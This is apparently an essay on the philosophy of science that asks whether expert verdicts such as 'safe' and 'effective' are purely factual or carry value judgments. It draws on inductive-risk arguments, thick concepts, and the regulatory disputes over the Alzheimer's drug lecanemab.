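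Their evidence about the FDA is less persuasive than their mathematics. They cite the agency's limits on experimental drugs for dying patients, but concede that outsiders can't easily see how it balances benefits against harms. They also report that the FDA roughly halved its review times between 1993 and 2003.

A third study suggests that both complaints could be right, about different diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the significance level that would minimise the expected harm from both errors. They estimated the harm of each error from data on the US burden of disease in 2010. At the usual level, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, the working-paper version put the best level at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which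 is less deadly, the best level was stricter than 2.5%.

If the sleeping-pill trial used a significance level of 27.9%, the pill would pass with an average gain of only 2.5 minutes. That standard would be foolish for insomnia, but someone with untreatable pancreatic cancer may have little to lose from a useless drug and a lot to gain from one that works.

A significance level is the probability that a useless drug will pass a trial, not the probability that a verdict is wrong. Rudner blurred the two when he wrote that someone who uses a 5% level will be mistaken once in twenty times. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a trial at the 2.5% level detects 80% of those that do. About 80 good drugs pass, along with about 23 of the 900 useless ones, so a drug that passes has a 78% chance of working. By the decision rule, a regulator should approve it unless approving a useless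 drug is more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting a good one.

Choosing a significance level with a calculation like that of Isakov and colleagues still requires value judgments. Someone has to put a figure on how bad each error is, and measures of the burden of disease themselves depend on how bad people think it is to live with various illnesses. The advantage is that critics can see these figures and change them.

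### Probabilities instead of verdicts

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting any of them. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. In *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk?*, Henschen uses mice instead of monkeys and suggests that a probability of 0.95 might be high enough to justify injecting the mice but not the children.

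Jeffrey pointed out that if the scientist simply accepts the hypothesis, she can't serve both the doctor and the vet. A standard strict enough for the doctor would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. It would be better to tell them both the probability and let each decide. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may use for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

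Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This is reasonable for private beliefs, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without accepting a theory about how confident she is. But a scientist can't publish a probability without choosing a figure. Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

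A probabilist can also reply to Rudner that uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself, as MacGillivray (2019) notes in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. If an expert thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, she can report 0.7. She can also say how much she would expect to revise that figure if new data arrived. This avoids Rudner's regress only if she can assign sensible weights to the possibilities.

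Medicine can put Jeffrey's proposal into practice through Bayesian analysis, in which researchers begin with a probability, called the prior, based on earlier information and revise it as the trial's results come in. The FDA has issued draft guidance on using these methods in drug trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the draft's description of the prior as information from before the study instead of a subjective belief. A Bayesian analysis can supply the *p* in the decision rule but not the losses.

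Even so, scientists can seldom choose freely how to report their results. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who must communicate their results to policy makers. Suppose an agency asks an adviser to call a chemical either "probably toxic" or "possibly toxic", and she thinks the two labels fit almost equally well. She may reasonably ask which label would do more damage if it misled people.

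The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested that scientists can escape such choices by hedging their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. An expert who isn't sure that a pill causes exactly two extra falls a year per thousand users can say that it causes between one and four. If she still has doubts, she can widen the range or say only that an increase in falls is possible. Eventually she will reach a statement that nobody could sensibly dispute, whatever their values, and Betz held that she should give policy makers that statement.

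Hedging has drawbacks, however. "Between zero and forty extra falls" may be beyond doubt but of little use to a patient deciding whether to take the pill, and an official might treat it as an excuse for doing nothing. MacGillivray quotes a founder of cancer risk assessment who thought that officials disliked uncertainty because it made their decisions harder to defend, although other researchers have found officials quite willing to consider it. The expert also has to decide which doubts are reasonable. Betz could correctly answer that everyone treats some claims, such as that arsenic is poisonous, as certain for all practical purposes, but many of the claims that regulators need are much less certain.

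### Keeping assessment separate

MacGillivray thinks Rudner and Douglas misdescribe what risk assessors do. In his view, assessors mostly estimate how large a risk is, and seldom need to accept or reject the hypothesis that there is one. He thinks values belong in a later decision analysis, which sets out the options, the probability of each outcome and how good or bad it would be. An assessor who adjusts an estimate to be cautious makes that analysis harder, because nobody can tell how much of the figure comes from the evidence and how much from caution.

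MacGillivray gives the example of a flood. Officials could move people away, build levees or improve evacuation plans. If an assessor exaggerates the danger, the result might be a few unnecessary drills or the destruction of a town, depending on the plan. She can't say how bad her error would be without knowing which plan the officials will choose, and adjusting her estimate for each plan would be hopelessly complicated. MacGillivray also complains that supporters of the argument from inductive risk tend to treat overregulation as harming only industry, when it can also use up public money that would have protected people from something else.

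The main difficulty for his view is the earlier choices that Douglas described. The seven pathologists couldn't wait for officials to finish a decision analysis before reading the slides, and officials who saw only the final counts couldn't tell which slides were borderline. Douglas concluded that scientists have to take responsibility for such choices because nobody else can.

MacGillivray answers that scientists can calculate the results under several plausible choices and report them all. For the rat livers, this might mean publishing how the seven pathologists voted on each slide and calculating the risk both with the borderline cases counted as tumours and with them left out. That would be a clear improvement on a bare majority vote, because the officials could see how much the result depended on the doubtful slides.

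But nobody can report every alternative. The Red Book committee listed more than 50 points at which someone assessing a chemical must make a choice. With only two options at each point, there would be more than a million billion combinations. Most would probably give similar answers, and an expert could ignore them, but she would need judgment to decide which to examine. MacGillivray accepts that analysts can rarely describe every uncertainty fully and that the attempt can be very expensive. His method reduces the number of hidden choices, and so reduces the need for assessors to weigh errors privately, but some choices will remain hidden.

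### Shared conventions

Another way to keep individual scientists from weighing errors is to give them all the same rules. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that research communities adopt conventions, such as the 5% significance level, that fix how much risk of each error their members may take. They do this because scientists need to rely on one another's results without knowing one another's values. If one toxicologist used a 20% level because she feared pollution and another used 0.1% because he feared regulation, a reader would have to investigate each of them to know what "significant" meant. Wilholt considers a researcher biased if they depart from the conventions to make a favoured result more likely.

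Wilholt's view explains better than Rudner's what is wrong with rigging a study. A company might test a hormone-like chemical on a strain of rat that hardly responds to hormones. It could claim that it was only weighing the consequences of error by its own values, and nothing in Rudner's five steps rules this out. Wilholt can reply that the company broke a shared rule that its readers relied on.

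A convention still strikes a balance between errors, even if the scientist who follows it never thinks about them. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook according to which there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels and no rigid theoretical justification for them. MacGillivray makes the same point about regulatory guidelines. They leave individual assessors less freedom than Rudner supposed, but the responsibility for weighing the errors falls on the institutions that write the guidelines. He thinks this is more sensible, because an institution has the time and authority to weigh them openly.

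If Isakov and colleagues are roughly right, a single significance level for every disease is too strict for some patients and too lax for others. A regulator could set a different level for each disease, but it would then have to say openly how bad it considers each kind of error, something it can avoid by using a single traditional level.

### Labels and estimates

None of these replies removes the value judgment from a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose experts follow Jeffrey and MacGillivray and tell an official only that a drug has a 60% chance of doing net good. Approving it is reasonable only if wrongful approval is less than one and a half times as bad as wrongful rejection, and refusing it is reasonable only if wrongful approval is at least one and a half times as bad. The official may never have compared the two errors, but she can't defend either decision without doing so.

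The label then doesn't show how she made the comparison. A cancer drug with a 50% chance of doing net good and a headache pill with a 95% chance might both deserve approval, and both would count as "effective". A patient can't work out either probability from that word. A defender of the factual view can say that the standard itself sets how strong the evidence must be, as with Nagel's guinea pigs, but then whoever wrote the standard has already compared the errors.

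An estimate such as "two extra falls a year per thousand users, and probably between one and four" is less exposed to the argument. The expert who gives it doesn't have to decide whether anyone should take the pill, and people who weigh the errors differently can all use it. Values may still have influenced her earlier choices of method and data, as Douglas argued, but this doesn't make the estimate a matter of opinion. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk*, argued that although some methods are more protective than others, scientists can examine whether the evidence supports the resulting estimate, because that depends on what the substance does.

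Readers can treat a pathologist's total as an upper limit if she says she counted every borderline slide as a tumour, and as a lower limit if she says she counted none of them. A manufacturer and an environmental campaigner could accept both figures if they trusted the pathologists to recognise which slides were borderline.

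## Whether stating the standard makes the verdict factual

Defenders of the factual view think an expert who calls a sleeping pill safe should state the standard she is applying. Critics doubt that anyone can express everything "safe" means in factual terms, or think scientists who tried would lose something worth keeping.

### Rewriting a verdict

Suppose a trial finds that a sleeping pill brings sleep nine minutes sooner and causes two extra falls a year per thousand users. An expert could turn her verdict into a conditional in stages:

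1. This pill is safe.
2. This pill seldom causes harms of kind D. (D is a list of harms, here only falls.)
3. This pill causes no more than N harms of kind D. (N is two a year per thousand users.)
4. This pill causes no more than N harms of kind D and provides at least benefit E. (E is falling asleep five minutes sooner.)
5. If a sleeping pill is safe whenever it causes no more than N harms of kind D and provides at least benefit E, then this pill is safe.

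Because of inductive risk, she would also have to state how strong the evidence must be. Once she has, the truth of the conditional depends on the trial and not on anyone's values. As with the speed limit, people who dislike the standard can still accept the conditional.

The conditional leaves out the expert's approval of the standard. When she said "this pill is safe", she implied that two falls were few enough, which she doesn't imply by stating the conditional. Anyone who accepts the standard can combine it with the conditional and deduce that the pill is safe. If the conditional leaves out nothing else, the original verdict consisted of a factual statement and a value judgment, and the expert can make the factual statement alone.

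But the word "safe" also seems to cover harms that nobody thought to list. Suppose some users drive their cars while still asleep. Sleep-driving is not a fall, so the conditional remains true, but few people would still call the pill safe. The expert could add sleep-driving to D, but another unlisted harm might turn up next year. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone could complete the list.

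### Thick concepts

Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral words. Bernard Williams distinguished thick ethical concepts, such as "brave" and "brutal" in The Ethics Blog's examples, from thin ones, such as "right" and "wrong". Someone who calls a soldier brave both praises and describes him, since nobody can be brave without facing danger or difficulty. Calling the soldier's action right expresses approval but reveals little about what he did.

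Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised him without needing to add that he is a bad teacher. But a historian can write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, and support this with evidence like any other claim about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers have used such words to test whether there is a robust distinction between facts and values.

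R. M. Hare thought the distinction survived because a thick concept is a description plus an evaluation. On this kind of analysis, "courageous" means roughly that someone faced danger to promote an end he valued, and that this counts in favour of what he did. The description alone determines which acts are courageous, so a person who saw nothing good in courage could identify them as accurately as anyone else. Simon Blackburn held a similar view in 1984 but had abandoned it by 1998.

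"Overweight" seems to work as Hare suggested. Doctors usually apply it to adults with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25 or more. A man who weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall has an index of about 26, whatever anyone thinks of being heavy. If "safe" worked like this, the conditional would leave out only approval.

John McDowell argued that nobody can divide thick concepts in this way. People call it cruel to torture a prisoner, mock a stammer or leave a dog alone for a week, but not to drill a child's tooth, which may hurt more than the mockery. Someone who didn't understand why people object to cruelty could memorise these examples and still not know whether to call a practical joke cruel. In McDowell's view, we can't assume that some value-free description fits all cruel acts and no others.

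McDowell's argument is persuasive about understanding cruelty, but a person can understand an evaluation without sharing it. An expert who cares little about falls could learn what worries a health ministry and predict which pills it would call safe, including pills unlike any it had seen. Her prediction would be factual even if she could not reduce the ministry's concerns to a list. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, also thinks that McDowell assumes too much about his opponents, the non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes instead of stating facts.

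Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, defend a more modest separation. They allow that people may need to make evaluations to know what a thick concept applies to, but think thin concepts such as "good" can explain these evaluations. In one of their analyses, an act is courageous if what makes it good is that the agent accepts a risk of harm to himself for goods greater than that harm. A man who runs into traffic to save his hat is therefore not courageous, and we have to compare the hat's value with the harm he risks to see this.

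By analogy, a safe pill might be one that is good in a certain respect because its possible harms are small enough. A philosopher could separate the parts of the word's meaning, but an expert would still have to decide what was small enough before sorting pills into safe and unsafe. This account fits "safe" better than Hare's because it explains both why the word has so much factual content and why two experts who agree about the number of falls can disagree about whether the pill is safe.

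### Möller's argument about safety

Möller applied this debate to risk and safety. He argued that both are thick concepts and that people's use of "safe" will not match any purely natural description, such as one in terms of probabilities and numbers of deaths, in every case. Lowrance had found a value judgment in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but Möller thought values also enter earlier, when someone judges how large the risk is.

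Part of his case is a version of G. E. Moore's "open question" argument about goodness. Whatever description of a safe pill an expert gives, a competent speaker can agree that a pill fits it and still sensibly ask whether the pill is safe. This test isn't conclusive, because water is H2O and people could once sensibly ask whether it was. But chemists answered that question by studying water, and it is hard to see how any study could show how many falls a pill can cause and still be safe.

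Möller uses the example of two bridges to illustrate his earlier claim that safety depends partly on uncertainty. A traveller in the jungle comes to an old wooden bridge that looks unsafe, though local villagers have told her that such bridges break less than once in ten thousand crossings. At another bridge, a team of scientists travelling with her inspects it carefully and puts the chance of breaking at one in five thousand. She might reasonably feel safer on the second bridge, even though the stated probability is higher, because the scientists' figure is less uncertain.

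A defender of natural descriptions can reply that the uncertainty belongs in the probability, as in the Bayesian approach that Hansson describes. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 5% chance that the villagers are badly mistaken and that the bridge breaks once in a hundred crossings. Her overall probability of a fall is then

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700. That is roughly three times the scientists' figure, so the second bridge is safer on probability alone.

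This reply fails if the traveller has no basis for her 5%, as with a poorly studied drug. Möller points out that researchers have proposed several measures of such uncertainty and have not agreed on one. Choosing a measure may therefore involve a value judgment, but an expert can leave that judgment to the traveller by reporting a range, here from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

Möller's other main case concerns who bears the risk. Some countries put cables along roads to stop cars from running off, but a motorcyclist who hits a cable may suffer worse injuries than if he had left the road. Suppose a country has a million car users and 20,000 motorcyclists, and the cables prevent ten deaths a year among car users but cause two among motorcyclists. Total deaths fall by eight a year, while each motorcyclist's annual risk of death rises by one in ten thousand. Möller doubts that we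 should call these roads safer just because total deaths have fallen. He reported that Norway had banned such cables while neighbouring Sweden was installing more.

An expert can describe this case without taking sides by saying that the roads are safer for people in cars and more dangerous for motorcyclists. Someone who still asks whether the roads are safer overall may want to know the total number of deaths, which is a fact, or whether it is fair to protect people in cars by putting motorcyclists at greater risk. Unfairness seems to be more a reason to reject the cables than to think them dangerous. Möller distinguishes the size of a risk from its acceptability, and he admits that intuitions about this case vary. The case therefore supports his thesis less well than the bridges do.

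Defenders of the factual view can best reply to Möller by accepting that no natural description matches "safe" in every case. An expert who uses the conditional doesn't need such a description, because she is judging one pill by one standard, not defining the word. She can let others decide whether a pill that meets the standard deserves to be called safe. But the conditional then replaces the original verdict rather than translating it. Defenders can therefore claim that experts could do their work without calling anything "safe", but not that the experts who do call things safe are only reporting facts.

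Even if "safe" is irreducibly evaluative, verdicts of safety need not be matters of taste. McDowell believes that moral claims can be objectively true. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, Möller's later project on the philosophy of risk concluded that the evaluative aspects of safety don't threaten its objective ones.

### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova focuses more on what scientists would lose by stating only conditionals. She calls an empirical generalisation a mixed claim if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Some psychologists understand well-being as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as functioning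 well, with competence and a sense of meaning. To choose among these, a researcher has to judge what is good for people. "This pill rarely causes serious harm" is also a mixed claim, because someone has to judge which harms are serious.

A researcher can rewrite a claim as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Alexandrova accepts that the researcher can then assert it without endorsing the definition, but she objects that somebody still has to choose which definition to use. Researchers might borrow one from the people they study, but those people disagree with one another, and any way of resolving the disagreement involves a value judgment. They might test every definition, but there are too many, including those from traditions that identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state.

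Researchers could also leave the choice to moral philosophers or elected officials. Alexandrova objects that value questions keep arising throughout a study, down to practical details of the protocol, so scientists would constantly have to consult somebody. She worries more that this would waste what scientists have learned about values from their research. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

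Peters (2020) defends the conditional against these objections in *Values in science*. Researchers can use the definition that most people in a community hold, or report how many people hold each definition. They can also choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which requires only the scientific value of thoroughness. If psychologists know more than officials about what is good for children, officials who do their job properly will listen to them.

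Some of these answers suit regulators better than others. A ministry can report that 70% of surveyed patients would accept two extra falls a year per thousand users, and that is a fact even for people who side with the other 30%. But it can't use a lack of earlier studies as its reason for choosing which harms of a drug to measure, because patients need to know about the harms that matter most. Peters is right that officials can make the value judgments without wasting scientists' knowledge. But that doesn't answer Alexandrova's complaint about constant interruptions, which resembles Douglas's point about the pathologists who had to classify borderline slides.

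Peters also denies that evaluative definitions make science itself value-laden, because one could regard defining terms as a step before science. He admits that this choice depends on a value judgment about what deserves to be called science. The question matters less for official verdicts, because a patient who hears only that a pill is safe receives the definition and the measurement together, whether or not defining terms counts as science.

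Alexandrova and Peters agree that mixed claims carry two dangers. The first, which Alexandrova calls inattention, is that scientists may not notice their own value judgments. She cites an economist at the British Treasury who told a civil servant that "evaluation" simply meant cost-benefit analysis. The second, imposition, is that scientists may build into their work a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject.

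Peters argues that conditionals help with both dangers, inattention and imposition, because a researcher who uses one has to state her definition and doesn't claim that it is the best. This seems right about inattention, but conditionals do less to prevent a regulator from imposing its standard. A ministry that bans a pill for exceeding two falls has imposed that limit on every patient who would have accepted three, however carefully it worded its findings.

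Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, provided they uncover the value judgments in their methods, check whether their conclusions would survive disagreement about those judgments, and consult the people concerned. Lewens (2025) offers some support in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*. He answers the fear that scientists who rely on values will believe whatever they wish were true, arguing that good ethical argument has its own discipline. A toxicologist who has thought hard about which harms matter may well have something to teach officials, but she can state the conditional and then argue openly for the standard. Her knowledge about values is then available to everyone, and people who reject her argument can still use her data.

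### Obstacles to stating the standard

Experts often have no written standard to state. The FDA weighs benefits and risks case by case, and an experienced doctor may call a pill safe without knowing how many falls would have changed her mind. This shows that people seldom separate the facts in a verdict from the values, but the doctor can do so without a general rule. She can list what she knows about this pill, including the two falls and the nine minutes, and add that she thinks the benefit is worth the harm. Another doctor can accept the list and disagree with her conclusion. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about whether a value-free description could fit every case, and the first doctor is describing only one pill.

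A stated standard may not cover new cases, which is a more serious obstacle. Möller asks whether driving between two cities is more dangerous than flying if many of the fatal car crashes are suicides. Driving might be more dangerous only if we count the suicides. The same problem arises if a ministry limits the number of deaths per million users of a sleeping pill, and most of the deaths turn out to be deliberate overdoses. An expert might leave these out because the pill kills nobody who takes it as directed, or include them because the manufacturer could have sold it in smaller packs. If the ministry never considered overdoses, she can't settle the question by taking more measurements.

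The ministry can amend its rule so that experts can again apply it without making that judgment themselves. But it can't foresee every such case, and if it added a clause against "any other serious harm", experts would have to judge what was serious. So probably no fixed factual standard will match people's use of "safe" in every future case. The expert can still separate fact from value in a particular verdict by reporting the number of deaths with and without the overdoses and saying which figure she compared with the limit.

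People also tend to take the bare word "safe" as advice. *Thick concepts and reasons for action* (Davis, 2022) examines the claim, associated with Williams, that thick concepts provide reasons to act. "Safe" seems to do so, since a patient who learns that a pill is safe has lost one reason not to take it. But some evaluative words allow a more detached use. An inspector who certifies food as kosher isn't advising everyone to eat it, and hardly anyone thinks he is, because people know the word refers to rules that only some of them follow.

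Experts could likewise avoid giving advice by saying that a pill "meets the ministry's limit on falls". European chemical assessors already do this when they report only whether a substance meets the legal criteria. A verdict can therefore be separated from advice, although people's habit of hearing "safe" as advice shows that this rarely happens in practice. That habit also limits what an expert can achieve by defining "safe" in a footnote. If she knows that patients will take the word as a recommendation and uses it anyway, she is partly responsible for what they do.

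A technician can truthfully report that a pill meets the limit while thinking the limit is far too lax. The ministry can't disagree with the standard so easily, because when it lets a company sell the pill based on her report, it is treating two falls as few enough.

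## Cases in which the same evidence yielded different verdicts

In July 2023 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab (sold as Leqembi). A year later the European Medicines Agency examined the same main trial and recommended refusing it. Critics of the view that such verdicts are purely empirical cite cases like this one. They argue that if data alone settled whether a drug is safe and effective, competent agencies with the same data would reach the same verdict.

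Different verdicts are evidence of different values only if other explanations fail. Suppose drug agencies in two countries review the same trial of a sleeping pill and only one approves it. The country that rejects it may have more frail old people, for whom a fall is more dangerous, or it may already have a better pill. Its law may require the agency to consider the price. Its officials may expect doctors to ignore a warning against prescribing the pill to the frail. Two agencies with the same values could disagree for any of these reasons, or because one of them made a mistake.

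### One trial of lecanemab

Lecanemab is an antibody that helps clear amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In the main trial, Clarity AD, 1,795 people in the early stages of the disease received infusions of either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. The main measure was the CDR-SB, a scale from 0 to 18 on which clinicians give higher scores for worse dementia. The European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) reports that scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo.

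Both groups got worse, but the people on lecanemab got worse by 0.45 points less. The neurologist Nick Fox, in UK DRI's *Comment*, described this as a 27% slowing that saves around five months over an 18-month treatment. A sceptic can just as accurately call it less than half a point on an 18-point scale.

The main harm is swelling or bleeding in the brain, which doctors detect on scans. Swelling appeared in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 1.7% of those on placebo. Small bleeds appeared in 16.9% of people on lecanemab but were also fairly common on placebo. Most of these people had no symptoms, but some had large bleeds that put them in hospital. The risk is higher for people who carry the ApoE4 gene variant, and highest for those with two copies.

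When the FDA approved lecanemab, FDA official Teresa Buracchio said the trial had verified that the drug was "a safe and effective treatment". The agency required its most prominent kind of warning about swelling and bleeding. It advised doctors to test patients for ApoE4 before starting treatment, but did not exclude people with two copies.

The EMA's committee refused lecanemab in July 2024 because it considered the effect on decline too small to counterbalance the risk of serious harm. Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding people with two copies of ApoE4. The European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) reports that in November the committee recommended approval for patients with one copy or none. Among the 1,521 such patients in the trial, 8.9% of those on lecanemab had swelling, compared with 1.3% on placebo. Scores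 rose by 0.53 points less on the drug (1.22) than on placebo (1.75).

These percentages imply that about a third of the treated patients with two copies had swelling. They may also have gained less from the drug, since the average benefit was slightly larger when patients with two copies were excluded, but 274 people are too few to establish that.

The EMA could have reversed its verdict without changing its values, because the drug had a better ratio of benefit to harm in the narrower group. For every 1,000 patients in the whole trial, the drug prevented 450 points of decline and caused 126 − 17 = 109 extra cases of swelling, or about 4 points for each extra case. For every 1,000 in the narrower group, it prevented 530 points and caused 89 − 13 = 76 extra cases, or about 7 points for each. A regulator that required at least 5 points of benefit for each extra case would refuse the drug for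 the whole trial population but approve it for the narrower group. This calculation is crude because it ignores the bleeds and treats every case of swelling as equally bad.

Other regulators ended up close to the EMA's second position. Britain's drug regulator licensed lecanemab in August 2024 for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4. Australia's regulator initially rejected the drug and confirmed its refusal in March 2025 because it did not think the benefit outweighed the risks. It approved the drug that September with a similar limit on ApoE4. The European Commission, which has the final say in the EU, asked the EMA to look at newer safety information before granting approval in April 2025.

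### What the agencies disagreed about

The table separates the reasons that several bodies gave.

| Body | Verdict | Factual reasons | Evaluative reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, July 2023 | Approved for early Alzheimer's disease | The drug slowed decline; it can cause swelling and bleeding, especially in people with two copies of ApoE4 | The benefit is worth the risk if doctors and patients are warned |
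| EMA, July 2024 | Refused | Scores differed by 0.45 points; some patients had large bleeds | The difference is small and does not outweigh the risk |
| EMA, November 2024 | Recommended for people with no more than one copy | This group had less swelling and a similar benefit | The benefit outweighs the remaining risk if doctors monitor patients |
| Australian regulator, March 2025 | Refused | The trial showed some benefit and some serious harms | The benefit does not outweigh the risk |
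| NICE, June 2025 (draft) | Advised against routine funding in England | The drug delays decline by four to six months; treatment also requires infusions and scans | The benefit is too small to justify the cost |

The first two rows make the most useful comparison because the FDA and the EMA were judging the drug for the same broad group of patients. In its stated reasons, the EMA accepted that people on lecanemab had declined more slowly but called the difference small. It did not accuse the FDA of misreading the trial. The geneticist John Hardy, commenting for UK DRI, thought that the agencies had looked at similar data and reached different conclusions about whether the benefit was worth rare but serious side effects. His colleague Bart De Strooper attributed the disagreement to a cultural difference between regions in attitudes to risk and innovation.

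A difference in values probably explains part of the disagreement, but the case doesn't prove that it explains all of it. Both agencies approve drugs by weighing benefits against risks, so the law does not obviously explain the difference. Patients in both places also lacked a well-proven alternative that slowed the disease. But the EMA decided a year later, when doctors had more experience of the drug's harms, and it may have been less confident that clinics would detect swelling in time. When it later approved the drug, it required a programme to control access, with brain scans before treatment and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses.

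Disputes over funding are weaker evidence about the meaning of "safe" and "effective", because the bodies that decide on funding answer a different question. El Español's *El rechazo a financiar un segundo fármaco contra el alzhéimer despierta temores* (2026) reports that Spain declined to fund lecanemab and then donanemab, a similar drug from Lilly, citing the drugs' therapeutic and social value and the need to use public money rationally. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Lecanemab* (2026), a German panel found that lecanemab had no added benefit over treatments that only relieve symptoms. The panel was comparing lecanemab with other drugs, while the EMA was relying on a trial against placebo. Both the Spanish authorities and the German panel could accept the EMA's verdict and still reach these conclusions.

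In England, too, the drug is licensed, but whether the health service will fund it is unsettled. Brizmohun (2026) reported in *NICE To Reassess English Funding Rejections Of Leqembi And Kisunla* that NICE agreed to reconsider its rejection after the companies won their appeals. By July 2026 its committees had met for a fourth time and the companies were in talks with NICE, according to the journalist Devon Marshall (2026) in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*. A lower price could change NICE's decision even if no one changed their view of the drug's safety or effectiveness.

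The Canadian case is less clear. Health Canada approved lecanemab in October 2025, but the agency that advises on public funding issued a draft recommendation against it. Eisai (2026) complained that this agency had reached a fundamentally different conclusion about the drug's benefits and risks, not just its price. If that is accurate, the two Canadian bodies were answering much the same question about the same drug and population, and the case would be a better example than the Spanish or German ones.

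### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of lecanemab and six other antibodies against amyloid, with 20,342 participants in total. Cochrane's summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, calls the effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia after 18 months "trivial", and the effect on everyday functioning "small at best". Brain swelling affected 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 on placebo.

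Lead author Francesco Nonino said in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* that the drugs "make no meaningful difference to patients". He was distinguishing statistical significance from clinical relevance, as critics of antidepressants had done. On dementia severity, the antibodies' average advantage was equivalent to about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB.

*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva, 2026) points out that Cochrane uses "little or no difference" as a technical term for an estimated effect that is small compared with a threshold of importance. There can still be strong evidence that the effect is not zero. A patient who reads the phrase in a summary could easily take it to mean that the drugs do nothing.

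Eisai, the Alzheimer's Association (an American charity) and many researchers objected that the review had pooled drugs that were too different. Of the 17 trials, 15 tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva calculate that four of the seven antibodies removed plaque incompletely or not at all, so an average across all seven may be a poor guide to how well lecanemab works. In Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*, Associate Professor Macfarlane, an Australian clinician, argued that failed trials of other drugs are irrelevant to a patient deciding whether to take an approved one.

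Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, objected on behalf of European specialists in nuclear medicine that the reviewers had pooled drugs that remove amyloid with drugs that don't. This is a strong objection to the reviewers' claim that removing amyloid does not help patients. If several drugs failed to remove it, their poor results don't show what happens when a drug succeeds. The objection is a weaker defence of lecanemab itself. Nonino and his co-authors replied that they had also analysed each drug separately, and that each one's average effect was below the thresholds.

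Lecanemab's advantage of 0.45 points on the CDR-SB is below the usual minimal important differences, which are about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment (the stage before dementia) and 2 points for people with mild dementia. Apart from the pooling, then, the main question is whether those thresholds are right.

There is good reason to doubt it. People on placebo declined by an average of 1.66 points in 18 months, so a drug that stopped the disease completely would still have missed the 2-point threshold. Patients with mild dementia probably declined faster than this average, but even the 1-point threshold requires a drug to prevent 60% of the average decline. Researchers derived these thresholds from drugs that relieve symptoms, whereas a drug that slows a long illness may bring more benefit later than it does in the first 18 months.

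Some supporters of the drugs argue that half a point is already valuable. *Clinical meaningfulness of anti‐amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease* gives the example of memory, where half a point can separate slight forgetfulness from a moderate loss that interferes with daily life. The paper also warns that an average difference of this size does not mean every patient benefits that much.

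More data could settle much of this disagreement, but it would not establish how much a drug must slow the disease to make a 1 in 13 chance of extra brain swelling worth taking. Researchers could find out whether lecanemab works better in particular groups, such as people with little tau, another protein linked to the disease. They could report how many people with swelling have symptoms, which Cochrane said most trials had failed to do. They could also estimate the effect on deaths more precisely. Cochrane wrote in its summary that the antibodies "do not increase deaths", but its estimate is compatible with anything from 26% fewer deaths to 86% more.

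### What five years of treatment can add

Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (November 2026) announced results for 351 people who had taken lecanemab continuously for five years. There was no longer a placebo group, because people on placebo could switch to the drug after 18 months. The companies therefore compared the 351 with patients in ADNI and BioFINDER, two outside studies of how Alzheimer's normally develops.

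| Time since starting lecanemab | Less decline than in ADNI | Less decline than in BioFINDER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.00 points | 1.42 points |
| 4 years | 1.78 points | 2.24 points |
| 5 years | 2.05 points | 2.54 points |

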